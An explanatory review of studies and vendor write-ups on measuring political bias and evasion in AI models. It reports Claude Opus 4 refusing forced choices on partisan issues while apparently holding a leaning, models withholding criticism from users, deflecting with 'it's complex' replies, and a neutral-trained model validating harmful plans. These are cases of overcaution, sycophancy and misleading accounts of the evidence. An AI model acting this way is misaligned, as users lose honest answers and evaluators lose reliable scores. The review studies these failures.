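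The even-handedness score compares two replies only with each other, so two equally empty ones might pass. The refusal score catches open refusals but may miss vague replies. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a related problem with GPT-5 as the grader, which sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply had only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. The Claude grader did not pass such pairs.

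OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each phrased from five political positions. A grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without a valid reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Older models scored up to 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Personal opinions were among the most common faults, and refusals were rare.

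Under these rules, a model loses points for giving an opinion or refusing without justification, but not for saying too little, which isn't one of the five faults. The safest reply is therefore a summary of several views.

Both companies exempt settled questions from the call for balance. Anthropic wants several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. But neither describes control questions to check whether a model recognizes when a matter is settled. Evaluators who use paired prompts could even penalize a model that does. If a pair asks what research supports each of two positions and only one has good research behind it, the two replies should not be equally well supported.

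A cruder measure scores refusals the same as neutral answers. In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly ten models answered survey questions on 20 subjective topics, from 0 for neutral to 1 for extreme, and counted refusals as 0. The models scored between 0.36 and 0.79 when they answered without reasoning first, so all of them took stances, but a model that refused every question would have been rated perfectly neutral.

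### Claude Opus 4's refusals to take a side

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested how arguments change models' stances on 107 issues from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website about public debates. Each prompt named two positions, A and B, and required the model to choose one. The researchers first asked each model about each issue 90 times without providing any arguments.

Claude Opus 4 refused more than 30% of the time on 19 issues. Its refusal rate was 83.3% on gun control, 74.4% on reparations for slavery and 37.8% on abortion. The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained this behavior deliberately, and Anthropic's published training goals support that suspicion. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on character traits that include discussing different perspectives on subjects such as abortion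 rights and gun control without taking sides. The test did not allow such a discussion, so Claude could withhold an opinion only by refusing.

Going by the published percentages, Opus 4 refused to answer on gun control 75 times, replied in favor 13 times and replied against twice. It seems more likely that the model had a leaning it usually withheld than that it was undecided, though the 15 replies may not be typical.

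When the researchers added arguments to the prompt, even balanced ones, Opus 4 almost never refused, so it was clearly able to choose. Perhaps the arguments turned a request for its opinion into a request to assess a debate, which its training allowed. Or perhaps training had given it a habit of refusing when the question came without arguments. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show what Opus 4 would have chosen without the arguments, because arguments change models' answers a lot. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on removing historic statues, but it supported removal in 100% of replies after reading only arguments in favor and opposed it in 97.2% after reading only arguments against.

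Some issues in the set can serve as controls. All five models that took the full test chose the same side on climate change essentially every time, so Opus 4's refusals didn't extend to that heated topic. Its refusals didn't follow disagreement about values either, since the same five models favored medical aid in dying in about 99% of replies, leaving almost no room for refusals. Opus 4's reluctance seems to have depended on how partisan an issue is in the United States.

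Other models often took sides on international disputes too. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, including Kashmir and the war in Ukraine. They classed only one of the 216 combinations of model and issue as unclear.

### Judging an opinion for its author and for a stranger

A model might also withhold a verdict because the person asking would dislike it. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear), Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) looked for this by showing seven models the same Reddit posts in two ways. The posts were 200 accounts of personal conflicts and 400 unpopular opinions. The researchers first asked for comments on each post, attributed to an unnamed narrator or an anonymous internet user, worded the request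 five ways, and took the majority verdict. In a new conversation, they then sent the post alone, as if the user had written it.

Models often judged the narrator of a conflict to be in the wrong but didn't say so when the narrator was the user. They withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of these criticisms. It was much rarer for models to criticize the narrator only when the narrator was the user.

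Models rarely turned disagreement with an opinion into full agreement. Llama softened 46.8% of its disagreements into partial agreement. GPT-5 more often gave the user no stance, doing so in 23.5% of the cases where it had partly agreed and 17.6% of those where it had disagreed, though the second figure represents only about 9 posts.

Li and colleagues read the replies that took no stance and found four ways of deflecting:

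- The model engaged with the least controversial part of the post. When a user accused a political group of hypocrisy and cited hostile comments, for example, models replied that online discussions can become heated.
- It restated the opinion and added that the issue was complex or that there were many perspectives. Gemini did this most.
- It turned to the user's feelings, which DeepSeek did most consistently.
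- It asked an open-ended question that changed the subject, as GPT-5 sometimes did.

The second of these resembles a multi-perspective answer but doesn't say what the perspectives are.

Telling the models about the user's mood made them more evasive. When the system prompt described the user as angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that were replaced by no stance rose by 63 percentage points, and for distress it rose by 58. These figures come from about 38 posts, but Gemini showed large increases too. Claude barely changed in response to these system prompts, but when the user said in the conversation that they were distressed, the share of criticisms it withheld in the personal conflicts rose by 16 points.

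The comparison is good evidence that models adapt their verdicts to the listener, but the first prompt also asks for an evaluation, while the second contains only the post. A model might say less in response to the second because nobody asked it to judge. Adding "What do you think of this?" to both versions would remove that difference. The missing request wouldn't explain the effect of mood, since the request was the same with and without the emotional information.

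The first verdict may not be the model's true opinion either. The models blamed the narrator in 58% to 94% of the conflicts, and being asked to evaluate someone's actions may itself lead them to criticize.

### Training a model to stay neutral

If models flatter users by endorsing the users' actions, a developer could train them never to take a stance. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*. They had the model write several replies to each prompt and trained it to prefer those a judge model had labelled neutral.

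One of the researchers' tests used 1,000 statements in which users described harmful behavior or plans, such as cheating on a partner. They measured sycophancy as the share of explicit stances that endorsed the user, ignoring neutral replies. The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers of replies. PlurPO is their alternative method.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Endorsed the user | Criticized the user | No explicit stance |
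|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 75 | 843 |
| Trained to be neutral | 6 at most | 6 at most | 994 |
| Trained with PlurPO | 24 | 831 | 145 |

The neutral model was the best of the three if judged only by how few endorsements it gave, but it hardly ever told users that their plans were wrong. It also accepted users' accounts of the situation and validated their emotions far more often than the PlurPO model did. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral model replied that the user's feelings were valid and that everyone goes through tough times, while the PlurPO model called cheating a betrayal of trust. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people read neutral replies as approval, so the neutral model may have encouraged users without explicitly endorsing anything.

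PlurPO uses several points of view during training but lets the final reply take a side. The model first lists people whom the user's behavior could affect. For a researcher who wants AI to write peer reviews, the list included people whose papers were under review. The model then writes ten possible replies, and a frozen copy of it predicts whether the user and each of three affected people would accept or veto each reply. Training favors replies that everyone accepts over those that anyone vetoes.

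The researchers also tested pairs of accounts in which each party to a conflict told their own side. Models should not excuse both, and PlurPO cut the share of pairs in which they did from 62.9% to 26.6%. However, a model that gave no verdict on either narrator would score a perfect 0%. In ordinary accounts where Reddit users had blamed the narrator, the share of narrators the model excused fell from 75.0% to 34.1% with PlurPO, but the model also blamed more narrators whom Reddit users had cleared.

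On general requests for advice, the share of explicit stances that endorsed the user fell from 82.6% to 48.9%, close to the rate in human replies. The rates are close partly because the researchers chose the settings to fit the human rate on separate questions of the same kind. The model endorsed users less with each further round of training, so another developer would need similar data to know when to stop.

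### Telling restraint from evasion

Asking for a model's judgment in a separate conversation can show that it is able to form one, and swapping the user's side can show that its verdict depends on who is asking. Neither test detects a model that avoids definite answers with every user. To detect that, evaluators need control questions that are as controversial as the others but have settled answers. A model that lists several views on whether vaccines cause autism is responding to the controversy instead of the evidence. Forcing it to choose would then show whether it knows the answer.

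Where the evidence is mixed, evaluators also have to check how much weight the reply gives each view, which none of the even-handedness tests above measures. They could ask readers to estimate from the reply alone how well the evidence supports each view, then compare those estimates with experts' own. A reply that described two sides at equal length would fail this test if the experts thought one was much better supported.

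A model may have a view on a question of value and be right to withhold it, as a teacher may decline to tell a class how to vote. If evaluators find that view in another conversation, that doesn't prove the model should have volunteered it. That depends on whether the user asked, what harm silence could do, and how much influence a chatbot should have over people's politics, and no test can measure the last of these. Evaluators can still check whether the model is open about withholding its view. It is open if it says "I'd rather not take a side on abortion", but not if it claims that the evidence is divided when it isn't.
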